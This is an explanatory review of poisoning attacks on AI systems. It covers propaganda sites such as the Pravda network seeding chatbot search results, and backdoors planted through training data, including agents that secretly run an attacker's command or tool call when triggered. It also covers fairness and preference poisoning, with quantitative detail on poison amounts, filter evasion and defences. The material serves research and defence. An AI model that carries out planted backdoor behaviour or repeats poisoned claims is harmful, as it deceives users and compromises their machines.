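Businesses have a motive to influence these answers. The Cornell researchers cite an estimate that search engine optimisation, the trade of making pages rank higher, is worth more than $80 billion a year. The newer *generative engine optimisation* aims to get a company's content into AI-generated answers. Marketers report that it raises profits, but their evidence is mostly anecdotes and their own case studies.

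Publishing web content for AI models to read is often legitimate. A manufacturer that publishes accurate specifications in a form a model can easily read improves the evidence, but one that posts fake customer reviews on Reddit poisons what the model retrieves. Such poisoning has reached health advice. After an early version of the Cornell paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements recognised that they were under attack and changed their rules. The researchers then ran 460 questions about poorly studied supplements through Co-STORM, with one page altered, and 10% of the reports recommended a nonexistent compound.

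### The Pravda network

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, traced the network's administration to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit organisation, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month. The organisation inferred that the articles are intended for machines and called the tactic *LLM grooming*, where LLM stands for large language model.

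The term applies whether developers collect the articles as training data, which would be data poisoning, or a chatbot fetches them while it answers. The best documented cases are of the second kind. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a US company that tracks false claims in the news, describes a chatbot that cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published the report two weeks later, on 6 March, so the chatbot had almost certainly found the article by searching.

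For that report, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to them in a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt designed to elicit misinformation, which in some cases included instructions meant to get round the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of their answers, rebutted them in 48.22% and gave no useful reply in the rest.

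Seven weeks later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different figure, with only 21 of 416 answers (5%) supporting the false claim. Of its 13 prompts, five came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims that major media had already debunked, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. The paper attributed the problem to *data voids*, topics with so few reliable sources that a search returns whatever else exists.

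| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45 (15 claims, 3 wordings) | 13 |
| Times each chatbot received a prompt | 1 | 8 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Counted as repeating a claim | Stated it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirmed it |
| Repeated a claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

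The last row is the most informative because the two studies differ much less on links than on repeated claims. Chatbots fetched Pravda pages at broadly similar rates in both, so most of the disagreement comes from what the chatbots did with a claim and how the researchers counted it.

Different coding rules contribute to the gap between the figures. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim, even with a warning to be careful, while Alyukov and colleagues counted it only if it confirmed the claim. About a third of their answers with Pravda links presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", and NewsGuard might well have marked some of these as failures. Both rules are valid, but NewsGuard's measures whether a falsehood reaches the reader without a proper rebuttal, while the other measures whether the chatbot endorses it.

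NewsGuard's prompts were also harsher, since a third of them were attempts to produce misinformation. But this can't explain the whole gap. When asked plainly whether Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the false story that they had. The choice of chatbots may matter as well. The second study didn't include six of NewsGuard's ten, and Gemini produced about two thirds of the answers in that study that supported a false claim.

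The passage of time may explain the rest of the difference in results. A widely reported audit gives journalists a reason to debunk the claims in it, and their articles then fill the gap in reliable information. In November 2025 Alena Radina, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers, she wrote in an article for UTS (2025). Her test was informal, but it is a reason not to treat a rerun of old prompts as a repeat of the original experiment.

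Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard released neither its full prompts nor a coding scheme, and that it mixed claims the chatbots endorsed with claims they flagged. NewsGuard defines its three scoring categories in its report and defends the hostile wording of its prompts as reflecting how people use chatbots, but outsiders cannot recode the chatbots' answers. The second study's 416 answers come from only 13 prompts, and three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same verdict each time they received the same prompt, so the evidence is much narrower than the number of answers suggests.

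They attribute the Pravda links to data voids because all 34 came from the ten narrow prompts rather than the three about well-known claims. If grooming had worked, they argue, the links would have appeared across all types of prompt. This is a fair test of whether propaganda has changed a model's weights, but a poor test of retrieval poisoning, because planted pages should succeed first where they have little competition. We would therefore expect the same pattern from a deliberate campaign as from an innocent shortage of sources.

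### What larger audits found

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The test used ten false claims from the news in general, not a new sample from the Pravda network, so the change from 33% does not show that chatbots have become better at resisting that network's claims.

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, attribute the alarming figures on chatbot propaganda to small samples. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Even when the question came from propaganda, fewer than 10% of answers aligned with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions.

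In October 2026, GDI found that about 70% of answers repeated a contested claim, based on 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. It had built its questions from known data voids, and its count included answers that repeated a claim but also rebutted it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. The two audits can both be right, because a model may fail often on questions that fall into a data void and still fail rarely overall if few questions do. Neither audit measured how often real users ask such questions, which is why Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregate usage data.

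*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), written for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, is the largest study of an election. It analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These results fit neither grooming nor data voids well. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations, and most of the rest led to openly Russian state media and institutions. Exposure did not rise before the vote, and it was highest on well-documented topics, where the data-void account would predict the least exposure.

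Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the assistants' retrieval practices mattered more than a coordinated campaign. The flat trend is only modest support for this, since a year-round campaign would not cause a rise before an election. The gap between languages is stronger evidence. Russian-speaking voters received answers that were generally factual but drew far more on a hostile state's media, and the assistants rarely identified those sources as state-affiliated. Maristany de las Casas had found that language made little difference, but tested only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. In that study, 18% of answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda sites, which also suggests that the covert network was not the main cause.

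### Whether filling a void is an attack

Retrieval poisoning requires somebody to plant content for a model, whereas a data void can exist without anyone doing anything, so it is not an attack. For example, Google's AI Overviews recommended putting glue in pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit, which was written too early to have been aimed at AI Overviews.

Propaganda written for people is harder to classify. On 20 October 2026 a fake video falsely accused a Texas Senate candidate of misconduct, and researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. By the next morning Google's and Microsoft's AI tools were repeating the accusation, according to Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). The story was so new that no reliable reporting on it existed yet. But the video drew more than 850,000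 viewers on its first day, and Brandt considers it unclear whether the group was targeting chatbots at all, so their error may have been a side effect of an attack on voters.

Planted content and gaps in reliable information often occur together. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, as the Russian defence ministry claimed. Mainstream media had not covered the capture because, according to GDI, it had not happened. News outlets seldom report that something did not happen, so whoever invents an event is likely to have the only pages about it. Mistral's answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that no evidence supported the claim.

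An investigator can test whether particular pages caused an answer by removing them from the search results and asking again. GDI tried this with Claude, using a list of 191 sites. When the sites were not blocked, 30 of 34 answers drew on them, and when they were blocked, only one did. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar in the two conditions (10 and 13), but the sample is too small to show whether blocking had an effect. The claims may have reached Claude through other sites, which NewsGuard had warned would happen if developers only blocked Pravda's domains. An investigator can also leave the suspect pages in place and add an accurate one. If the false answer then disappears, the shortage of reliable sources was part of the cause, regardless of who wrote the suspect pages.

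Neither experiment reveals intent. The pattern of publication is better evidence of it. A site that copies state media wholesale should cover obscure and well-reported subjects in roughly the same proportions as its sources do. A campaign that targets gaps in reliable information should publish disproportionately on subjects for which searches return few reliable results. Alyukov and colleagues think the Pravda network resembles the copying site, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

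The Pravda network's tiny readership could mean that it writes for machines, but also that it produces volume to impress its funders. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. NewsGuard's other evidence of intent is a talk in Moscow in January 2025 by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist, who said that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Dougan was describing his own methods, and NewsGuard does not show that he directs the network. Instructions to the network's staff, or payments tied to appearances in chatbot answers, would be much stronger evidence of intent.

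## Poisoned training data and how little of it is needed

A planted web page affects a chatbot's answers only while the system can fetch it. If a developer collects the same page as training data, it can affect the model's weights, and that effect can remain after the page is gone. But the attacker has to choose the text long before the model exists, usually without knowing how the developer will filter the data or train on it.

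### One optimisation inside another

Write C for the developer's clean data, P for the attacker's poisoned data and k for the number of documents the attacker can add. The developer trains on the mixture and arrives at weights θ*. A score A measures how far those weights serve the attacker:

attacker: maximise A(θ*) over every P of at most k documents

developer: θ* = the weights θ that minimise L(θ) on C and P together

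The developer trains the model without knowing that the data contains poisoned examples. The attacker has to choose those examples without testing them on the developer's model, because each test would take a full training run. An attacker can test them on small models, but that helps only if the results carry over to large ones.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the developer's loss as a weighted average, where ε is the poisoned share of the data:

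L(θ) = (1 − ε) × L_clean(θ) + ε × L_poison(θ)

The type of attack depends on what A rewards. If A rewards errors on all inputs, the attacker wants to degrade the model's output in general. One old method is to flip the labels of training examples, as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes. If A rewards errors on inputs chosen in advance, such as one company's malware file, the attacker wants a targeted failure and doesn't need to alter those inputs later. For a backdoor, A rewards the attacker's chosen behaviour when a trigger is present and normal behaviour when it is absent. This lets the attacker choose which inputs to add the trigger to after the model's release. An attacker may also want to disadvantage a group or promote an opinion.

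Degrading a model's general performance takes a lot of poisoned data. A smooth loss is almost flat near its minimum, so if poisoning shifts the weights in proportion to the poisoned share of the data, ε, the loss on clean data rises only in proportion to ε². A tenth of the poison then does a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues prove this for smooth problems, but in the language models they trained, damage grew as a fractional power of ε, and the power changed with the model's size and the length of training. They still had to use larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do. Degradation also shows up in any ordinary test of the model, whereas a backdoor may not.

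### Why a rare trigger is cheap to teach

The linear model from the discussion of crafted inputs shows why a backdoor needs so few examples. Give it one extra input t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, with its own weight v. When the model trains on one example with correct answer y (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") and predicted probability p, the step changes v by

η × (y − p) × t

where η is the step size. In a clean example t is 0, so v does not move. Only poisoned examples change v, and clean examples never pull it back. Suppose η is 0.1 and a triggered input starts at log-odds of −3, a firm "no". If nothing else changes, about 40 poisoned examples labelled "yes" bring it to zero, whether the clean examples number a thousand or a billion.

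Ordinary accuracy survives for a related reason. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), a paper on attacks against chemistry models, gives a simple bound for a model that behaves exactly like its clean version whenever the trigger is absent:

error with backdoor ≤ error without it + P(the trigger occurs by chance in an input whose correct answer is not the attacker's)

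If that happens in one input in 100,000, the backdoor costs at most 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. No benchmark would register the difference.

A real network has no separate weight reserved for the trigger, so clean training can disturb what it has learned. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a small model whose features can adapt to the data. Its clean accuracy changes only in proportion to the square of the poisoned share. If that share falls by a factor of 100, they calculate that a model with fixed features needs a trigger 10 times as strong, and therefore more visible, while one that learns its features needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In their experiments on standard image datasets, feature learning gave the attacker the same advantage.

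Under this theory, if the clean data grow twentyfold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the attack needs a trigger about twice as strong. The theory therefore does not quite predict that a fixed number of poisoned examples will always be enough. Experiments are needed to find out how large language models behave.

### 250 documents at every size

Earlier studies usually assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would have to supply 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion, so large models looked safer than small ones.

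Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained 36 models on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio, and the other 36, all from the two smaller sizes, on half or double that amount. The training sets ran from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

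The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the *perplexity* of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for random text, and a rise of 50 meant visibly garbled output. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in each model, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

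The team then varied the mix of poisoned and clean data on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published its intermediate versions. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. When the poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. It made little difference whether poisoning began a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or near the end. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates, which would fit the step-by-step calculation above.

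Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the language switch needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, again across a hundredfold range of clean data. But lowering the learning rate on GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples required from 20 to 90.

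The order of the poisoned data mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Spreading the poison evenly through fine-tuning worked best. When it all came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. In pretraining, the German backdoor weakened only slowly over at least 1,700 further steps on clean data, and the speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison.

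### A harmful action that survives clean training

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish in pretrained models, before the stages that turn them into products. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a more dangerous behaviour through those stages. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens in the main experiment. They then trained each model to operate a computer, using only clean example answers, preference comparisons and reinforcement learning. The poisoning was meant to make the finished agent run a command of the attacker's choice on the user's machine when the trigger was present.

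They counted a test prompt as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts. The measure is generous to the attacker, since a behaviour that occurs independently in 1% of attempts would score 1 − 0.99³² = 27.5%. Hu and colleagues defend it on the ground that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The rates after all the clean stages were:

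| Weights | Trigger that occurs naturally in the target's work | Artificial trigger the attacker must place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three model sizes were trained on the same amounts of poisoned and clean text, so the amount of poison does not explain why the larger models did worse. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain rare associations more reliably through later training.

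Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean one. Without the trigger, poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and clean models never produced it. The behaviour was also rare straight after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format agents use. It emerged when clean fine-tuning taught them that format, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed it.

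Other evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment on a Claude model in which backdoors from fine-tuning outlasted standard safety training, especially in larger models. They also cite pretraining backdoors for harmful compliance that mostly disappeared. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a dormant backdoor, but it did not when the planted signal was weaker.

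The trend with size can also be reversed, with larger models keeping less of the poisoning's effect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over a rival, without a trigger. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect and one with 1.3 billion kept under 15%. A likely reason this differs from the backdoor result is that ordinary fine-tuning involves a model's general preferences but almost never includes a backdoor's trigger, so it has more chances to correct the preferences. The two studies also overlap little in model size, and neither includes models close to the size of the largest commercial ones.

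### A number or a percentage

"About 250 documents" and "0.1% of the data" sound like rival estimates, but the two studies also used very different amounts of poison. Hu and colleagues ran a few cheaper attacks on their 4-billion-weight model with the artificial trigger, and the smallest of these had nearly the same budget in tokens as the gibberish attack:

| | Gibberish, 13 billion weights | Command, smallest dose | Command, main experiment |
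|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 260 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Poisoned share | 0.00016% | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| Poisoned tokens | about 420,000 | 500,000 | 100 million |
| Poisoned documents | 250 | 2,500 | about 500,000 |
| Result | Strong backdoor in every run | Success on 1.4% of prompts | Success on 10.5% of prompts |

The document count in the last column assumes that documents average the same length as in the smallest dose. With almost the same number of tokens, one attack worked every time and the other hardly worked. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so these low figures show little more than that the behaviour persisted.

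Much of the gap comes from how difficult the two behaviours are to produce. Any random string counts as gibberish, so the model only has to abandon its normal output. The agent had to reproduce one exact command, in a format that did not appear in the poisoned data, after three further stages of training. Souly and colleagues also tested their models before any such stages.

Hu and colleagues never held the amount of poison fixed while increasing the clean data, so their percentages don't contradict the constant-number finding. *SilentCall* (2026) tests that finding more directly with a complex behaviour, in which a fine-tuned agent secretly calls a tool. Across 161 training runs, a 4-billion-weight model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, but it often did from about 1,000. The poisoned share had no consistent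 relation to success. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, but the result suggests that the required number depends much more on the behaviour than on the size of the dataset.

Training on clean data helped the attacker because the agent learned to behave normally when the trigger was absent. Without enough clean data, the hidden tool calls became easy to notice, so an attacker who adds more poisoned data than there is clean data risks exposure.

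*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that although 250 documents can make a mid-sized model produce gibberish, this does not prove that 250 could plant a complex behaviour in a frontier model. The later experiments support this objection, since both complex behaviours needed more poison, but they also make it less likely that complex behaviours are out of reach. Hu and colleagues' command was a fixed text, however, and they leave open whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program a coding agent edits.

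### Getting text into a curated corpus

In all these experiments the researchers put the poisoned data straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker has to get it past a crawler and several filters first. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger training set offers more places to insert a fixed number of documents, but that holds only if enough of those documents make it into the training set.

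Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments that an outsider posts on other people's web pages. They did not post anything on live sites. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of real pages and ran the pages through an open-source pipeline that prepares training data. The chance of inclusion is a product:

P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

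Just over one page in a thousand would carry the text into the corpus. Removing duplicate pages made no difference, and repeatedly rewording the comments to suit the filters didn't help the attacker much. At this rate an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. The 2,500 documents in Hu and colleagues' smallest dose would take nearly 2 million pages, and the main experiment's dose would take hundreds of millions.

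These totals could be too high or too low. Most pages fail at the first step because they have no comments, and an attacker could skip them. But moderators and spam filters would delete many comments, and stored pages don't show those deletions. The surviving comments would also be much shorter than the documents that Souly and colleagues used. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Neither study shows that 250 short comments would be enough.

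Attackers could also edit Wikipedia, as well as post comments. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would have been 0.27% of Dolma, a common open training set. This is an upper limit, but it exceeds the 0.1% in Hu and colleagues' main experiment. Curation therefore makes poisoning harder but does not rule it out, and the most realistic threat is simple behaviours that need few documents.

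### What filtering, rewriting and removal cost

Poison this rare is hard to filter out without losing far more clean text. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must get 2,500 as far as the filter, or 25,000 if it catches 99%. But a filter that wrongly discarded 1% of a 100-billion-token corpus would lose a billion clean tokens to catch at most 500,000 poisoned ones in the smallest dose above. Graf and colleagues propose more selective rules, such as stripping user comments before training or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.

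Another approach is to have a language model paraphrase the training data to remove odd strings while keeping the meaning. In Graf and colleagues' test, planted gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and a trigger string in 6.7%, but a planted claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Paraphrasing should therefore work well against the gibberish attack, but it may be less effective against Hu and colleagues' poison, some of which was ordinary prose.

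In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) measured protection and running time when developers fine-tune on poisoned data. They tested five backdoors on four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Their own method also gives the rewriting model similar examples known to be safe.

| Defence | When it acts | Attack success | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% | – |
| Rewriting with safe examples | Before training | 30.7% | 38.5% |
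| Rewriting without examples | Before training | 40.2% | 14% |
| CROW, which steadies the model's internal layers | During training | 68.6% | 95.5% |
| CleanGen, which screens each token | While answering | 49.0% | 619% |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | After training | 71.5% | None |

The success rates are averages over all models and backdoors, while the times come from one backdoor on one 8-billion-weight model. A developer needs to rewrite each dataset only once, but CleanGen slows down every answer. Rewriting with safe examples did not lower average benchmark scores for any of the four models. The best defence still left nearly a third of the attacks working, and the time it takes may not stay modest for a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens.

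Rewriting the training data also helped against poison without a trigger. Halloran and Bhatt mixed about 100 malicious examples into 5,000, and Llama-3.1-8B trained on the mix complied with 72.0% of harmful requests instead of 2.1%. When they rewrote the data before training, the model complied with 33.4%.

Removing a backdoor from a finished model can take few training examples if the developer knows what the backdoor does. Souly and colleagues took the GPT-3.5-turbo models that switched to German and trained them to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples countered the exact behaviour the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know the behaviour can't write such examples, and general safety training may not affect it.

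Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired attacks and defences from different stages in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* and found that a defence designed for one stage also seldom works against attacks from another. For agents, Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking actions before they run, by isolating the agent from the rest of the machine or asking a person to confirm risky commands. This works without any knowledge of the trigger. The detector in *SilentCall* caught all of that study's hidden tool calls and added about half a second per call on average, but it wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless calls. At that rate, 1,000 harmless calls a day would produce about 17 false alarms for someone to review.

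## Poisoning that makes a model unfair or slanted

An attacker can poison training data so that a model treats one group worse, or favours one side of a question, while each answer looks ordinary. A rejected loan application may look normal because lenders turn down many people for good reasons. A chatbot's unenthusiastic remark about a politician may look normal too. Unlike gibberish or a hidden command, which is obviously wrong as soon as it appears, this bias shows only when somebody compares many outputs.

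### Fairness attacks on classifiers

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, started from the usual two-level problem of data poisoning and changed the score A that the attacker maximises. They took a set of clean records and pretended that the correct decision was "accept" for everyone in the disadvantaged group and "reject" for everyone in the advantaged group. The score is the trained model's loss against these pretended answers:

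A = (sum of losses in the disadvantaged group, if "accept" were correct) + λ × (sum of losses in the advantaged group, if "reject" were correct)

The constant λ compensates for the difference in group size. The loss is large when the model rejects the disadvantaged group and accepts the advantaged group, so maximising it produces a model that decides this way. To raise the loss, the attacker calculates how a small change to a poisoned record would alter the trained model, then adjusts the record step by step.

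The team judged the result partly by *disparate impact*, the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate divided by the advantaged group's. A US guideline for employers, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as unacceptable. In the earlier example of two groups of applicants, acceptance rates of 40% and 60% give a ratio of 0.67, which fails the test.

Solans and colleagues tested the attack on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, which researchers use to predict who will be rearrested within two years. The poison widened the gaps between groups and reduced accuracy modestly, while a conventional attack on accuracy affected fairness much less. An attacker who could not see the target model or its training data could prepare the poison on a substitute model. But once the poison exceeded about 20%, this version of the attack became erratic and sometimes reduced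 accuracy enough to be noticed. Poison designed for logistic regression, the simple linear model used in earlier examples, had weaker effects on decision trees and random forests.

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, proposed a simpler method called anchoring. The attacker picks a real person and adds near-copies from the same group with the opposite outcome. The attacker surrounds a rejected member of the advantaged group with accepted near-copies, and an accepted member of the disadvantaged group with rejected ones, which moves the decision boundary past both people. The paper also suggests that some attackers could profit from biased loan decisions, while others might want to make a government agency's model look unfair to discredit it. The second kind of attacker wants people to notice the bias, so obvious bias does not rule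 out an attack.

### Why a naive Bayes model gives way

Chan and Tong proved that enough poison can make one type of classifier as unfair as possible. A *naive Bayes* model treats each feature of an applicant as a separate piece of evidence. For an applicant from group s with features x₁ to x_K, it calculates a score for acceptance (y = 1) and for rejection (y = 0), and chooses the higher:

score(y) = P(Y = y) × P(S = s given Y = y) × P(x₁ given Y = y) × … × P(x_K given Y = y)

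The first two factors multiply to the share of training records that come from group s and have outcome y. If N(s, y) is the number of those records, the odds of acceptance are

odds = [ N(s, 1) / N(s, 0) ] × F

where F is the feature evidence, meaning how much more common the applicant's features are among accepted people than among rejected ones. The model accepts if the odds exceed 1. An attacker can therefore shift the odds for a whole group just by adding records to it.

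In this example F stays fixed and the attacker adds 200 records to 1,000 clean ones:

| | Applicant from group 0 | Applicant from group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean records in the group | 250 accepted, 250 rejected | 300 accepted, 200 rejected |
| Feature evidence F | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Odds before | 250/250 × 1.2 = 1.2 (accept) | 300/200 × 0.6 = 0.9 (reject) |
| Poison added | 100 rejected | 100 accepted |
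| Odds after | 250/350 × 1.2 = 0.86 (reject) | 400/200 × 0.6 = 1.2 (accept) |

Both decisions flip, although the applicant from group 0 has much the stronger features.

The theorem describes what happens as the number of poisoned records grows. Adding k rejected records to group 0 shrinks the ratio 250/(250 + k) towards zero, and adding k accepted records to group 1 makes (300 + k)/200 grow without bound. The attacker also gives the poisoned records random features. As these records accumulate, every feature becomes about equally common among accepted and rejected people, and F approaches 1. Eventually the model accepts everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, so SPD and EOD both reach 1. Chan and Tong's proof also keeps the totals of accepted and rejected records equal, though those totals cancel out of the odds above.

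The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of poison. If F stayed fixed, a group 0 applicant whose features favoured acceptance 10 to 1 would still be accepted until the attacker had added 2,250 rejected records, more than twice the whole clean dataset. Random features would weaken F and lower that number, but it could still be high. Chan and Tong's practical attack uses less poison. It trains a stand-in model, finds real people whose predicted outcome does not yet match their group, and adds their records to the data with the outcome that does. Then it retrains the model and repeats. The attack requires no gradients, so it also works on decision trees.

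### How much accuracy the attack costs

Chan and Tong tested their attack on German credit records, a survey of drug use and COMPAS, with gender as the protected attribute. They describe it as stealthy because it preserves overall performance. Their results with as many poisoned records as clean ones do not support this. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, then the change in EOD:

| | German credit | Drug use | COMPAS |
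|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −0.410, +0.453 | −0.405, +0.825 | −0.419, +0.775 |
| Logistic regression | −0.235, +0.828 | −0.244, +0.834 | −0.281, +0.770 |
| Decision tree | −0.215, +0.765 | −0.205, +0.729 | −0.306, +0.775 |
| K-nearest neighbours | −0.185, +0.324 | −0.249, +0.749 | −0.044, +0.159 |

Accuracy fell by at least 18.5 percentage points in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception, K-nearest neighbours on COMPAS, also had the smallest rise in EOD.

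Some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Given the datasets' base rates, a model that decided on gender alone would be right about 51% of the time on COMPAS, 59% on drug use and 62% on German credit, so no attacker can combine maximum unfairness with good accuracy on such data. But a moderate bias can leave accuracy unchanged, as with the two equally accurate models in the earlier example. The claim that these attacks are stealthy is therefore more plausible when the attacker uses less poisoned data and aims for a smaller gap.

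Older attacks sometimes added more unfairness for each point of accuracy lost. On COMPAS with logistic regression, Mehrabi and colleagues' random anchoring raised statistical parity difference (SPD) by 0.608 and lowered accuracy by 13.4 points, while Chan and Tong's newer attack raised SPD by 0.768 and lowered accuracy by 28.1 points. But on the decision tree, anchoring slightly reduced SPD, while the newer attack raised it by 0.775. Since 2020, attacks have improved mainly by working on more types of model.

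A developer can also notice a drop of 20 points only if they know the earlier figure. If their first model was trained on poisoned data, they have nothing to compare it with and may conclude that the task is hard.

### Preferences and false beliefs in language models

A language model can slant its answers on any subject, so an attacker has far more possible targets. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The poison imitated conversations in which a user asks for a comparison and the assistant always favours the attacker's choice. It covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, and in the factual ones the attacker's choice was always false.

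After the models had undergone ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, the researchers asked about the same pairs in new words and checked whether the models gave a higher probability to an answer for the attacker's choice than to one against it. The poisoned models were consistently biased towards the attacker's choice, on both products and facts. One generated the false claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California, with false areas for both. The attack has no trigger, so it affects everyone who asks about the subject, and most filters would let the poison through because it is ordinary English.

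The test measures how much a model favors one of two prepared answers over the other, not how often a real user would read the false one. Graf and colleagues also planted a preference for a company and found that clean fine-tuning removed most of it, especially in their larger models. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size for this attack. They wrote their poison as conversations, the same format as the test, which may have helped its effect persist.

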